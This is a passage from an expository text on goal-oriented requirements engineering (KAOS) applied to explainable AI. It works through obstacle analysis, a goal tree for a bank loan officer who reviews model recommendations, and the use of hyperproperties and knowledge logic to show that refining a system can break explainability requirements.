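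The method therefore narrows the open question "what could go wrong?" to one about the necessary conditions for wheels to turn. Somebody still has to know the answer, because the aquaplaning obstacle cannot be derived without the fact that wheels do not turn during aquaplaning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest eliciting such facts from experts and clients as the analysis proceeds, and they stress that completeness is relative to what is known about the domain. A later technique that van Lamsweerde describes automates more of the search by using software to generate traces that violate the goal and a learning program to generalise from them. A person must still choose among the results and supply missing facts.

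Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their method on the London ambulance system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed its goals from the official inquiry report, derived obstacles to the leaf goals and compared these with what had happened. The obstacles covered the problems that occurred, notably inaccurate information, and many that could have occurred but did not. This is encouraging, although they already knew how the system had failed. The aquaplaning example has the same weakness, since it came from a past incident.

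The method also has an informal version that uses checklists. If an agent needs information to meet a goal, the analyst considers whether the information might be missing, late or wrong, and whether the agent might confuse it with something else or draw a wrong inference from it. Wrong inferences are relevant to the bank because an applicant can misread an accurate chart.

Once analysts have found an obstacle, they can try to eliminate it, make it rarer or tolerate it. To deal with aquaplaning, they could make the pilot responsible for reverse thrust, or find a better sign than turning wheels that the plane is on the runway. They could also weaken the goal so that it applies only when the wheels are turning, which removes the obstacle from the model but doesn't help a plane sliding along a wet runway. Van Lamsweerde and Letier require analysts to carry such a change through the rest of the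 tree, where it generally weakens the higher-level goals too, so someone responsible for stopping the plane has a chance to object.

### Why the leaves do not determine the parent

A complete refinement guarantees that the parent holds if the leaves do. But the leaves don't determine the parent, because the traces that satisfy all the leaves are a subset of those the parent permits, and one set can be a subset of many others.

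A small change to the autopilot's goal gives an example. Suppose the autopilot must enable reverse thrust if and only if it has just received a pulse:

Pulse ⇔ ○Reverse

The runway assumption and the sensor goal stay as they are. These three leaves now make a complete, consistent and minimal refinement of two different goals:

- Stopping: whenever the plane is moving on the runway, reverse thrust is available in the next state (Moving ⇒ ○Reverse).
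- Flight safety: reverse thrust is available only if the plane was moving on the runway in the state before (○Reverse ⇒ Moving).

Neither goal entails the other. A plane that never enabled reverse thrust would meet the flight safety goal and fail the stopping goal, and a plane that always enabled it would do the opposite. Yet both goals are refined into the same leaves, including the same assumption about the environment.

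The difference matters when something goes wrong. Aquaplaning is an obstacle to the stopping goal but not to the flight safety goal, because reverse thrust stays off when there is no pulse. Wheels still spinning just after take-off could be an obstacle to the flight safety goal, but they do not threaten the stopping goal. Suppose an engineer has to choose what the autopilot does when the sensor gives no clear signal. Enabling reverse thrust would serve the stopping goal, and leaving it off would serve the flight safety goal. An engineer who has only the three leaves has no basis for choosing.

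Two systems with different purposes can have the same leaf-level description, which is the first way refinement loses information. The minimality condition does not prevent this loss, because it excludes unnecessary subgoals but not additional parents.

KAOS avoids the loss at a later step. After refinement, the analyst translates each leaf given to the software into conditions on the program's operations, such as when it must switch a pump on and when it may not switch the pump off. Van Lamsweerde requires the conditions and the leaf to entail each other, so they permit exactly the same traces.

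Refinement would be much less useful if a refinement also had to permit exactly the traces that its parent goal permits. Reading people's diaries and asking them are both ways to find out when they are free, but the analyst could choose neither, because each is more specific than the goal. Allowing more specific refinements lets the analyst choose among designs, but it also means that the goal cannot be inferred from the design.

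A defender of KAOS can reply that nobody has to infer the goal, because the model still contains it. In the mine pump model in Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* (2002), the entry for each goal lists the goal it refines and the subgoals that refine it, and each condition on an operation is labeled with the goal it serves. A programmer who wonders why the software must turn on a switch can trace the condition to the goal of running the pump when the water is high, and from there to the goal of keeping the mine from flooding. A leaf can also have several parents, so an analyst could record both the stopping goal and the flight safety goal above the autopilot's leaf.

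This answers the example of the two aircraft goals well. The information is lost only when somebody hands over the leaves without the rest of the tree. But the answer also depends on the analyst having found all the parent goals. If the model contained only the stopping goal, it would pass every test of correct refinement, and the engineer with the unclear signal would make the wrong choice for flight safety. Van Lamsweerde notes that the documents analysts start from often don't state the higher-level goals.

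In interpretability research, people often pass on only the leaf goals. A developer at the bank who downloads a program that generates counterfactual explanations gets a precise task, but no record of whether the applicant wants to contest the bank's refusal or apply again.

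## Refining an explanation goal: the assumptions about the person who receives it

The bank wants its loan officer to override the model's wrong recommendations. A recommendation is wrong if it refuses somebody who would repay or approves somebody who would not. The scoring program cannot meet this goal alone, because the officer makes the decision. The bank gives her an explanation to help her notice errors, and a KAOS tree for the goal shows how much the bank has to assume about her for the explanation to work.

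### A tree for the loan officer

The tree is an original example, not one from the KAOS literature, and its deadlines are only illustrative. It covers one application at a time. The goal at the top is

Wrong ⇒ ◊≤4 h Overridden

where Wrong means that the model has made a recommendation and it is wrong, and Overridden means that the officer has decided against it. Applying the milestone pattern three times puts three stages before the override: the explanation appears on the officer's screen, she understands it, and she recognises the error. In the formulas, ∧ means "and".

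| Subgoal | In words | Formula | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | An explanation appears within an hour of every recommendation | Recommended ⇒ ◊≤1 h Shown | Scoring program |
| Understanding | The officer understands the explanation within an hour of its appearing | Shown ⇒ ◊≤1 h Understood | Loan officer |
| Recognition | If the recommendation is wrong, an officer who understands the explanation marks it as mistaken within an hour | Understood ∧ Wrong ⇒ ◊≤1 h Recognised | Loan officer |
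| Override | An officer who has marked a recommendation as mistaken decides against it within an hour | Recognised ⇒ ◊≤1 h Overridden | Loan officer |

The proof also needs two domain properties. The first is that a wrong recommendation is a recommendation (Wrong ⇒ Recommended), which is true by definition. The second is that a wrong recommendation is still wrong in the next state (Wrong ⇒ ○Wrong), and therefore in every later one.

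Suppose the recommendation is wrong. The explanation appears within an hour, and the officer understands it within the next hour. The recommendation is still wrong at that point, so she marks it as mistaken within a third hour and overrides it within a fourth. The refinement is therefore complete.

An officer who overrode every recommendation would also meet the top goal. A bank that wants some benefit from its model needs a second goal, that the officer does not override correct recommendations. The tree omits this goal for simplicity.

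### Which agents can realize the subgoals

The scoring program can realize the display subgoal, meaning ensure it by itself, provided that Shown means "on the screen" and not "seen by the officer". The program can detect when it has made a recommendation, and it controls the screen. It has to explain every recommendation because it cannot detect which ones are wrong.

The program cannot realize the understanding subgoal, because it neither controls nor observes whether the officer understands. The table gives this subgoal to the officer, but she does not fully control it either. She can choose to open the explanation and spend ten minutes on it, but she cannot choose to understand it. In KAOS at most one agent controls each variable, and Letier and van Lamsweerde suggest splitting a variable that several agents would need to control. Here the analyst can separate studying the explanation,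 which is up to the officer, from understanding it. That leaves a statement that nobody can guarantee:

Studied ⇒ Understood

This is a domain assumption about the officer, and whether it holds depends on her training, the wording of the explanation and how hard the model is to explain.

The recognition subgoal refers to the future, since whether a recommendation is wrong depends on whether the applicant would repay. The officer therefore has to respond to something that nobody can observe when she decides. The bank finds out over the following months or years if it approves the loan, but never finds out if it refuses, because there is no loan to repay.

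The reverse-thrust example replaced something an agent cannot observe with something it can, and the same tactic applies here. The officer cannot see future repayments, but she can see whether the applicant's file contradicts one of the model's reasons. For example, the model may have counted a $9,000 debt that the applicant has already paid off. Let Flawed mean that the model relied on something the file contradicts, and let Listed mean that the explanation includes this mistaken reason. Three statements can then replace the recognition subgoal, which gives the tree seven leaves.

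| Leaf | Formula | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Recommended ⇒ ◊≤1 h Shown | Scoring program |
| Study | Shown ⇒ ◊≤1 h Studied | Loan officer |
| Learning | Studied ⇒ Understood | Nobody |
| Visible flaw | Wrong ⇒ Flawed | Nobody |
| Faithfulness | Flawed ⇔ Listed | Explanation program |
| Recognition | Understood ∧ Listed ⇒ ◊≤1 h Recognised | Loan officer |
| Override | Recognised ⇒ ◊≤1 h Overridden | Loan officer |

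The new recognition leaf is within the officer's power only if Understood means that she can tell which of the listed reasons the file contradicts. She then recognises the error by using an ability she already has. The leaf still depends on her judging her own understanding correctly, and she may think she has this ability when she does not.

Of the seven leaves, only two are requirements on software, three are expectations of the officer, and two are assumptions that no agent can ensure.

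### Information goals and accuracy goals

KAOS has two categories of goal that come close to what the tree needs. An information goal is to keep agents informed about the state of something, for example by telling participants the date of a meeting. An accuracy goal is to make a record in the software match what it represents. For example, an ambulance service's incident form must give the true location. Van Lamsweerde writes that analysts often overlook accuracy goals and that violating them may cause major failures.

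The faithfulness leaf is an accuracy goal. The explanation is the record, and it has to match what the model did. The model is itself software, but the explanation program still has to observe it from outside. LIME only approximates the model, so a strict "if and only if" requirement is too strong for it. Letier and van Lamsweerde allow for such cases with accuracy goals that include tolerances and delays.

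Understanding resembles an information goal but fits the category less well. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list ways that delivering a message can fail: it may not arrive, it may arrive at the wrong place or time, or its content may be corrupted. Avoiding these failures is nearly enough to inform someone of a meeting date, because almost anyone who reads "Tuesday at ten" understands it. An explanation can avoid them all and still leave the officer with no idea whether the model was right.

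*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), which lists requirements for systems that explain themselves, similarly separates the correctness of an explanation from its understandability. It calls an explanation good only if it is correct and measurably helps the recipient to understand. It counts a person as understanding something if they have "one or several" abilities related to understanding, which range from recognising content to designing it. This definition is too lenient for the loan officer, because she would meet it even if she could only read out the longest bar on a chart, and that would not let her catch the repaid debt.

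Other definitions include the explainee, the person who receives the explanation, in the requirement on the system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) traces research on explainability requirements to a 2019 paper by Köhl and colleagues, who proposed a template. The analyst fills in the system, the target group, the context, the explanandum (the thing to explain) and its relevant aspect. For the bank, the completed template might be "The scoring program must be explainable for loan officers reviewing an application, with respect to the reasons for the score."

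This requirement includes two assumptions about loan officers, although it looks like a requirement on the program. Köhl and colleagues, as Leue and colleagues summarise them, define an explanation as information that, when processed in the context, makes any representative of the target group understand. The word "processed" covers the study leaf, and "makes any representative understand" covers the learning leaf. A developer who reads only the filled-in template will not see either assumption.

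*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) adds that a system is explainable if some means can produce an explanation for the target group. The means could be the system itself, another system or a human expert. A program that kept its explanations in a menu could meet this condition even if no officer ever opened it.

### A quiz in place of understanding

Since nobody can observe whether the officer understands, the bank might give her a quiz. The program could withhold the decision form until she has answered three questions about the explanation. In the tree, this is an alternative to the study and learning leaves:

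- Shown ⇒ ◊≤1 h Passed
- Passed ⇔ Understood

The program can observe the first. The second is an assumption of the same form as the one in the reverse-thrust example, that the plane is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.

Van Lamsweerde's example of a car with an automatic handbrake is a closer parallel, because it also involves a person's state of mind. The design assumes that the driver presses the accelerator if and only if she wants to set off. Van Lamsweerde finds obstacles by negating this assumption, which gives two cases: the driver presses the pedal without wanting to set off, or she wants to set off but doesn't press it.

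The quiz assumption can fail in two ways as well:

- Passed ∧ ¬Understood: the officer passes without understanding. The questions may ask only which bar is longest, or she may guess. With four options per question she has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all three, and if she can retry the same questions she will get there by elimination.
- Understood ∧ ¬Passed: the officer understands but fails. The questions may be badly worded, or may use a statistical term that she does not need for her work.

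Both threaten the goal. In the first case, the officer goes on to the decision without being able to spot the error. In the second, she may have spotted it, but the program doesn't give her the form she needs to override the recommendation.

### Obstacles between the screen and the decision

An obstacle only has to be possible, so one observed case is enough to include it in the model. The bank would still need to know how often the obstacle occurs before deciding how to respond.

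The most obvious obstacle to the study leaf is that the officer does not read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment with an attention test hidden inside an explanation. Of the participants who were shown the test, 87% failed it. The researchers admit they hid the test too well, but they also conclude that most participants did not read every explanation in detail. In all these trials, the AI agreed with the participant's first choice. The researchers ask whether people read explanations closely only when they hope to learn something new, such as when the AI disagrees with them. If loan officers behave like this, they will skip the explanation when they have made the same mistake as the model, which is when they most need it.

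Some people may not want an explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. All 18 had postgraduate degrees and experience with such systems, so loan officers may well differ.

The learning leaf can fail when the officer misunderstands the explanation. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's checklist divides confusion into several kinds, and three apply here. The officer may confuse instances, by reading the previous applicant's chart. She may confuse values, by mistaking last year's income for this year's. She may also confuse units, by reading a SHAP value of -0.35 as a fall of 35 percentage points in the chance of repayment when the model's output is on a different scale.

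Other obstacles affect an officer who has understood the explanation correctly. She might trust it because it looks technical and not check it against the file. This case is hypothetical, but *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports something similar from an eye-tracking experiment. Participants who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. The researchers interpret this as explanations replacing independent checking, though the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the advice. Three participants missed the explanations entirely.

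A loan officer who did the same would meet the study leaf but in doing so make the recognition leaf harder to meet, because she can find the repaid debt only by comparing the explanation with the file. KAOS checks that subgoals do not contradict each other, and these two don't, since an officer with enough time can do both. The check does not reveal that effort spent on one may leave less for the other.

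The visible-flaw assumption is the weakest in the tree. An applicant with a steady job and low debts may lose the job and default. The recommendation to approve was wrong, but every reason for it was accurate and nothing in the file contradicts them. No improvement to the explanation would help the officer catch this error. Other errors follow a pattern that she could learn, such as poor predictions for people with short credit histories. Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and a list of reasons for a single score does not explain how the system fails. They also needed access to people such as trusted engineers. An analyst could add knowledge of the system's failures or access to such people as an alternative way for the officer to recognise an error.

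An officer who recognises an error might still not override it. She may need a manager's approval, or the bank may count overrides against her. A better explanation would not remove either obstacle.

### What the development team receives

Hoffman and colleagues point out that the "explanation requirements" in the research literature are not close to instructions that an engineer could build from. The bank's analyst has to write such an instruction, and might write "Show the top five features." This is short and a developer can test it, but it leaves out the file, the repaid debt and what the officer is supposed to do with the features.

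A developer who has only this instruction could reasonably leave out the values to make the chart tidier, combine all debts into one bar, or put the chart behind a button. Each version still shows the top five features. Without the values, the officer cannot see that the model counted a debt of $9,000. If the chart combines the debts, she cannot tell which of them the model included. If the chart is behind a button, she is less likely to read it. The faithfulness leaf also fails if the mistaken reason ranks sixth, even though the program follows its instruction exactly.

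The instruction also leaves out the officers' working conditions. At one bank, officers have half an hour for each application and keep the file open beside the explanation. At another, they have two minutes and have to request the file from another office. The assumptions about the officer may be true at the first bank and are probably false at the second, but both development teams receive the same instruction to show the top five features.

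As with the two aircraft goals, the loss happens at the handover. The full KAOS model still contains the domain properties as separate nodes and the expectations of the officer as leaves. But here, linking the task to its parent goal would not be enough to prevent the loss. A developer could follow the link to the goal of overriding wrong recommendations and still not learn that officers have to check the reasons against the file, because that expectation is beside the task in the tree, not above it.

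### Recording the assumptions

One remedy is to hand over the assumptions together with the task, and to give each of them an owner and a test. Van Lamsweerde notes that it can be useful to record who owns which goal, and an analyst can do the same for assumptions. The owner should be someone who can do something about a false assumption, which often rules out the developers. A record for the quiz might look like this:

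- Assumption: an officer passes the quiz if and only if she can tell which listed reasons the file contradicts.
- Needed for: recognising wrong recommendations.
- Owner: the head of lending, who controls the officers' training and workload.
- Test: officers take the quiz and then review past applications in which the bank has planted one mistaken reason each. The owner compares how many errors officers find after passing and after failing.
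- If false: rewrite the quiz, or have a second officer check the file.

Ordinary requirements on explanations do not record the assumptions about the person who receives the explanation. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) say in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that an explainability requirement must state who needs the explanation, the context, the form, the level of detail and the criteria for acceptance or verification. An analyst could supply all of this for the instruction to show the top five features without mentioning that the officer has to compare them with the file.

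Asking officers whether they read and understand explanations would be an easier test to run, but a poor one. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality" in which people asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because they do not think of the disadvantages. Officers might likewise say that they would read one.

With planted errors, the bank does not have to wait for loan outcomes, since it knows which reasons it has falsified. But it cannot use them to test the visible-flaw assumption, which is about real errors. To test that assumption, the bank could take past loans that ended in default and count how many had a reason that the file contradicted, though it could not do the same for applicants it wrongly refused.

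The bank cannot record assumptions that nobody has thought of, and may discover them only through failures. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a method for discovering assumptions this way that builds on KAOS. They used a driving simulator to vary the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction, and looked for cases in which an automated braking system failed. Some of the failures involved children, who appeared small to the system. The analyst treats such failures as evidence of obstacles and changes the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions about the environment.

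The bank could similarly collect wrong recommendations that officers missed, though it has no simulator for loan officers. It would also have to be careful about changing the stated assumptions. If it found that officers did not read the explanations and responded by adding "officers read the explanations" to the model, the proof would succeed even though the officers still did not read them. Testing the assumptions would make it harder to keep a false one.

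Writing the records is probably the part that takes less effort. Obaidi and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to draft explainability requirements and check them against a guideline. Six requirements engineers wrote requirements 23.5% faster with it, and 18 developers rated the results about the same as requirements written by hand.

Testing takes more time, because the bank needs roughly 100 cases to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of planted errors that officers find. At ten minutes each, those cases take about 17 hours of officers' time, and comparing officers who passed the quiz with those who failed doubles that. The bank would have to repeat the test after a significant change to the model, the chart or the staff. The test also relies on the assumption that officers check files as carefully on an ordinary day as they do when they suspect a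 test.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier accept that analysts cannot pursue every obstacle, and they use a cost-benefit analysis to decide when to stop. The bank might test whether officers read the explanation and whether the quiz works, and only write down the other assumptions. A written assumption is useful even if it is untested, because a developer thinking of moving the chart behind a button can see that the design relies on officers reading it and knows whom to ask.

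## Why a goal about knowledge is not an ordinary system goal

In the tree for the loan officer, Understood is a variable like any other, true or false in each state. An analyst can write formulas with it without defining what makes it true. Logicians have a standard definition of knowledge that could supply this, but it doesn't fit easily into KAOS. Under that definition, whether an applicant knows why the bank refused her depends on what else could have happened, and a single run of the system does not contain that information.

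### Requirements on runs and requirements on systems

A KAOS goal is a set of permitted traces, so an analyst can judge each run of the system separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a set a trace property and give examples of requirements that cannot take this form. One is that the mean response time over all runs is at most one second. Whether a run with a mean of five seconds is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are.

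They call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. If T is the set of traces that a system can produce, the two kinds of requirement work like this:

- The system satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P.
- The system satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H.

P is a set of permitted runs, and H is a set of permitted systems. Any trace property can be rewritten as a hyperproperty by taking H to be the set of all subsets of P, but many hyperproperties do not correspond to any trace property.

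Most of Clarkson and Schneider's examples come from computer security. Noninterference, for instance, requires that the commands of high-clearance users make no difference to what low-clearance users observe. To check one run, an analyst has to show that the system could also have produced another run, without the high-clearance users' commands, in which low-clearance users observe the same things. Goals about what somebody knows also depend on which runs look the same to that person.

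### Knowing why in a hiring system

The knowledge operator K makes this precise. K_a φ, read "agent a knows φ", holds at a moment in a run if φ holds at the same moment in every run that has looked the same to agent a up to then. Two runs look the same to an agent if every variable she can observe has had the same values in both. Suppose a refused applicant has only a letter that gives her score. If either her age or her debts could have led to the same letter, she does not know that her age was the reason, even if it was.

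*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses this operator to define what it means for a system to be explainable. Its example is a simplified hiring system with a recruiter and an applicant. In each round, the recruiter chooses a preferred job (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender, and at the same time the applicant chooses a job and gender to apply with. If both match, the applicant gets an offer. The rounds go on forever, so "the applicant" stands for a stream of people.

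The system has two versions. In the explainable one, the applicant sees the recruiter's preference after each round. In the unexplainable one, the applicant sees only their own choices and whether there was an offer. The versions are otherwise identical and have the same traces.

Whether a system satisfies a goal in plain temporal logic depends only on its traces, and both versions have the same traces, so they satisfy the same such goals. KAOS goals about applications, preferences and offers therefore cannot exclude the unexplainable version without also excluding the explainable one.

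Finkbeiner and Siber's requirement of internal counterfactual explainability, or ICE, does separate them:

□(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

Here □ means "at every moment", and ⋁ is a long "or" over every pair α, β of attribute values (or their negations) with which the applicant could have applied. In words, the formula is "At every moment, if the applicant has no offer, then for some pair α, β, the applicant knows that they might have got the offer with α and β."

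The arrow ◇→ comes from the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of counterfactual statements. The statement is true if there is an offer in at least one of the closest runs, which are those where the applicant has attributes α and β and as little else as possible differs from the actual run. One run is closer than another if its differences from the actual run are some but not all of the other's differences.

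Suppose a woman applies for an IT job in a round when the recruiter wants a woman in sales. In the explainable version, she sees this preference afterwards. In every run that looks the same to her, the recruiter wanted a woman in sales, and she would have got an offer by changing only the job on her application. She therefore knows what would have worked, so ICE holds.

In the unexplainable version, a run in which the recruiter wanted a woman in accounting looks the same to her, and applying for sales would have failed in that run. Every pair of attributes is the wrong choice in some run that she cannot rule out, so ICE fails. She does know that something else would have worked, but ICE requires her to know that a particular pair would have worked, because K comes after the "or" in the formula. Finkbeiner and Siber also define a weaker requirement for cases where knowing that some alternative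 existed is enough.

(The model has an idle state, in which every run begins and nobody has applied. No offer is possible at the start, so on a literal reading ICE would fail there in both versions. It makes sense only for actual rounds of hiring.)

An analyst can also choose which changes to consider. An applicant cannot choose their gender for the next application, so Finkbeiner and Siber suggest leaving out runs with a different gender when evaluating what the applicant knows. The explainable version then fails ICE, since an applicant of the wrong gender has nothing useful to change. Those runs are still included for the recruiter, who therefore knows what would have made the difference. Likewise, in Górski's example of the applicant who was refused at 55, the analyst would exclude changes of age if the applicant wants to reapply, and keep them if she wants to contest the refusal.

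### What happens when refinement removes runs

Refinement narrows the set of runs a system can have. If a KAOS goal permits every run of a system, it also permits every run that remains after refinement removes some. The analyst can therefore safely work down a goal tree one step at a time without checking the goal again.

ICE doesn't have this property. Take the explainable hiring system, which has 36 combinations of the recruiter's and applicant's choices, and remove the 6 in which the choices match. The result is a company that never makes an offer. Its runs are a subset of the original ones, and the applicant still sees the recruiter's preference after each round. Every KAOS goal that the original system met still holds, but ICE now fails in every round:

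1. There is never an offer, so the formula always requires the applicant to know of a pair that might have worked.
2. For the statement (α ∧ β) ◇→ offer to be true, one of the closest runs must contain an offer. No run does, so the statement is false for every pair.
3. The actual run is always among those that look the same to the applicant, so they can know only what is true. They therefore know no such statement.

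ICE requires both that some change by the applicant would have worked and that the applicant knows which change. Removing the offers breaks only the first condition. The applicant in this example has arguably lost no information, since nothing they could have done would have got them hired and they may be well aware of it. The refinement is still unsafe, because a goal that held before the step does not hold after it, and the usual test for a correct refinement does not detect this.

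A milder change has the same effect. Finkbeiner and Siber describe a variant of the explainable system in which the applicant cannot qualify as an accountant, but the recruiter may still want one. They use this variant to motivate a broader requirement that also covers changes by the recruiter. The variant's runs are a subset of the original system's runs, so it is also a refinement, but it fails ICE whenever the recruiter wants an accountant.

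Something similar could happen at the bank. Suppose the specification lets the program either approve or refuse people who earn enough but have a recent bankruptcy. An applicant with a recent bankruptcy and a low income knows that with a higher income she might have got the loan. A developer then makes the program refuse everyone with a recent bankruptcy. This change only removes runs, but a higher income would no longer have helped her.

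In another case, refinement does take knowledge away. Suppose a company chooses whom to hire by lottery, so any applicant could get an offer, whatever their attributes and whatever the recruiter secretly prefers. A rejected applicant knows that they might have got the offer, and ICE holds. A developer then replaces the lottery with a rule that makes an offer exactly when the applicant's attributes match the secret preference. Every run of the new system was possible under the lottery, so the change is a refinement by the usual definition, but it produces the unexplainable hiring system.

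Some goals about knowledge do survive refinement. If the requirement is that a refused applicant always knows that the bank has refused her, removing runs cannot violate it, because it leaves fewer runs that she might confuse with the actual one. The problem in the examples above comes from the counterfactual statement inside the knowledge operator. Its truth depends on runs that did not happen, which refinement can remove.

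### The same problem with secrets

Security researchers had met a related problem much earlier. In an example of Clarkson and Schneider's, a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and which of the three it does is left open. Someone who sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that the first program could have produced, and it gives the secret away. (The lottery example has the same structure.)

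According to Clarkson and Schneider, refinement by removing runs is safe for exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties. If a system satisfies one of these, so does every system with a subset of its runs. All trace properties are subset-closed, and so are some security requirements, such as one that requires a system to behave predictably from the point of view of a low-clearance user. Secrecy in general is not subset-closed, and the hiring examples show that ICE isn't either.

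In *Reasoning About Confidentiality at Requirements Engineering Time*, KAOS researchers De Landtsheer and van Lamsweerde studied a Belgian payment card that stores money and whose balance only the holder should know. They warn that even if the balance is confidential in the model, programmers may introduce a leak in the finished product. Adding a feature can also cause a leak, as when a shop's terminal sounds an alarm because the balance is too low.

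In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic change refinement so that it preserves secrecy, by keeping the usual condition on runs and adding one about the observer. For every run of the new system, the old system must have a run that looks the same to the observer and from which she could already deduce whatever she can deduce from the new run. This holds if the new system's observable behaviour is included in the old system's and the new system can imitate the old one step by step.

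The repair does not carry over directly to explanations. Alur and colleagues limit what the observer can deduce, whereas an explanation goal requires that the applicant can still work out everything she could before the refinement. Even that would not be enough. The applicant who cannot qualify as an accountant sees as much as before, but no change on her side would now have produced an offer. An analyst with a goal like ICE therefore has to check it again on the refined system.

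### An auction that explains itself

Software can do this check on small systems. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can decide whether a given finite system satisfies a given formula in their logic. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) developed the approach further in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, where they built a prototype and tested it on several examples.

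Their main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls at every step. The first person to bid wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at the second step and Bidder 1 at the third. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at the first step or, with luck, at the second. In a blind auction, though, Bidder 1 sees only their own bids and result and whether the auction is open. They can't distinguish this run from one in which Bidder 2 bid at the first step, and in that run only a bid at the first step could have helped. So Bidder 1 does not know what they should have done.

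An auction can stay open for any number of steps, so no finite list of possible mistakes is long enough. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore use a new version of ICE:

□(ψ → ∃X. K_a(X ⇝ ψ))

In words, whenever the outcome ψ occurs, there is some X that agent a knows caused ψ. Here ψ is that Bidder 1 has lost, and X is a pattern in Bidder 1's own bids, such as not having bid in the first two steps. Two other requirements have the same form: external explainability, where X concerns the other agents' actions, and full explainability, where X concerns all agents' actions.

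Publishing all the bids would solve the problem but expose the other bidders. Finkbeiner and colleagues give a similar example from hiring, in which a company tells a rejected applicant that their salary request was too high. If the applicant then sees the company accept a very similar application, they can infer something about the other person's salary. In the auction, the privacy requirement is that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is currently bidding, written □¬K_1(b2).

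A third design announces that the first bid has arrived without revealing who made it. The prototype gave these verdicts for auctions with three bidders:

| Auction | Additional information for bidders | Internal | External | Full | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public | Everyone's bids | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explainable | A signal when the first bid arrives | Yes | No | No | Yes |

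The signal shows Bidder 1 how early they would have had to bid, which is what they need. But the third design is not private when there are only two bidders. If the signal comes and Bidder 1 has not bid, they can tell that Bidder 2 has. The prototype detected this case, which an analyst thinking about a typical auction could easily miss.

The new version of ICE is more lenient than the old one towards systems in which nothing would have helped. If Bidder 1 could never win, they know that no change in their bids would have made a difference, so the requirement counts the loss as explained. The company that never hires would therefore pass. The lottery example still breaks the new version, however. A rejected applicant knows that chance decided under the lottery, but under the secret preference the cause of the rejection depends on something the applicant cannot see.

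The formula that the algorithm checks contains "there is some X", where X stands for a set of runs. Logics that allow such statements without restriction are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can check them in general. Finkbeiner and colleagues allow X to stand only for causes. Each outcome at a given moment has exactly one cause in their sense, so the algorithm does not have to search for X. It only has to compare the causes across all the runs that look the same to the agent, checking that each candidate run belongs either to all of these causes or to none.

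Checking ICE for the explainable auction took 0.86 seconds with two bidders and 8.03 seconds with five. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of bidders, but none of the checks on the three auctions took much more than ten seconds. The largest systems in the experiments had a few thousand states. For requirements like ICE, the checking time grows polynomially with the size of the system. For formulas that nest the knowledge and cause operators inside one another, the memory needed in the worst case grows as a tower of exponentials.

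A few thousand states is not many for a bank, since a scoring model with four inputs of ten values each has 10,000 possible applicants before the analyst represents anything that happens over time. The method is better suited to the procedure around the model, such as which letters the bank sends and what they contain, than to the model.

Explaining one run is an easier problem when the explanation isn't meant for a particular observer. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) look for the smallest set of events in a run that guarantees the outcome. In their example, a program shares a resource between two users but never grants it to the second once the first has asked for it. If the first user asks at the start, that request alone is a sufficient reason why the second user never gets access. Checking a proposed reason of this kind takes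 only polynomial memory. The check still involves comparing runs, since the events are sufficient only if every other run that contains them has the same outcome. This approach does not model an observer, so it does not address whether she could have worked out the reason from what she saw.

### A variable for "knows why"

A KAOS analyst might object that none of this machinery is necessary. The bank could add a state variable KnowsWhy and write an ordinary goal:

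Refused ⇒ ◊≤30 days KnowsWhy

This is a trace property, so removing runs cannot violate it. It also distinguishes the two hiring systems, whose traces differ once KnowsWhy is part of the state. The variable becomes true after a rejection in one system and stays false in the other.

KAOS already has something like this variable. In *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, van Lamsweerde gives each agent a local memory of properties. An agent believes a property if the property is in its memory, and knows the property if it is also true. He adds that the analyst needs domain-specific axioms for when a property enters or leaves the agent's memory.

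The difficulty has moved into those axioms. For the hiring system, the analyst might assume that an applicant who sees the recruiter's preference knows why there was no offer:

PreferenceSeen ⇒ KnowsWhy

This assumption is reasonable in the original explainable system, at least for an attentive applicant. Suppose the applicant can no longer qualify as an accountant. They still see the preference, so under the assumption KnowsWhy is still true and the goal still holds. But if KnowsWhy was supposed to mean that the applicant knows what they could have done differently, the assumption is now false whenever the recruiter wants an accountant. Refinement kept the formula but changed the facts that had made it a good description of what the applicant knows.

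The assumption about turning wheels in the reverse-thrust example failed in a similar way when the runway was wet. With KnowsWhy the failure is harder to notice, because a design decision elsewhere in the system can cause it. A developer who changes which applications are possible has no obvious reason to reread an assumption about what applicants learn from seeing a preference.

The variable is still useful because an analyst can give the assumption an owner and test it with real people, as with the loan officer's quiz. The analyst can also combine the variable with the logic by writing the goal with KnowsWhy and running the formal check on a small model whenever the set of possible runs changes. The check shows whether there is still something to know.

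### An ideal reasoner

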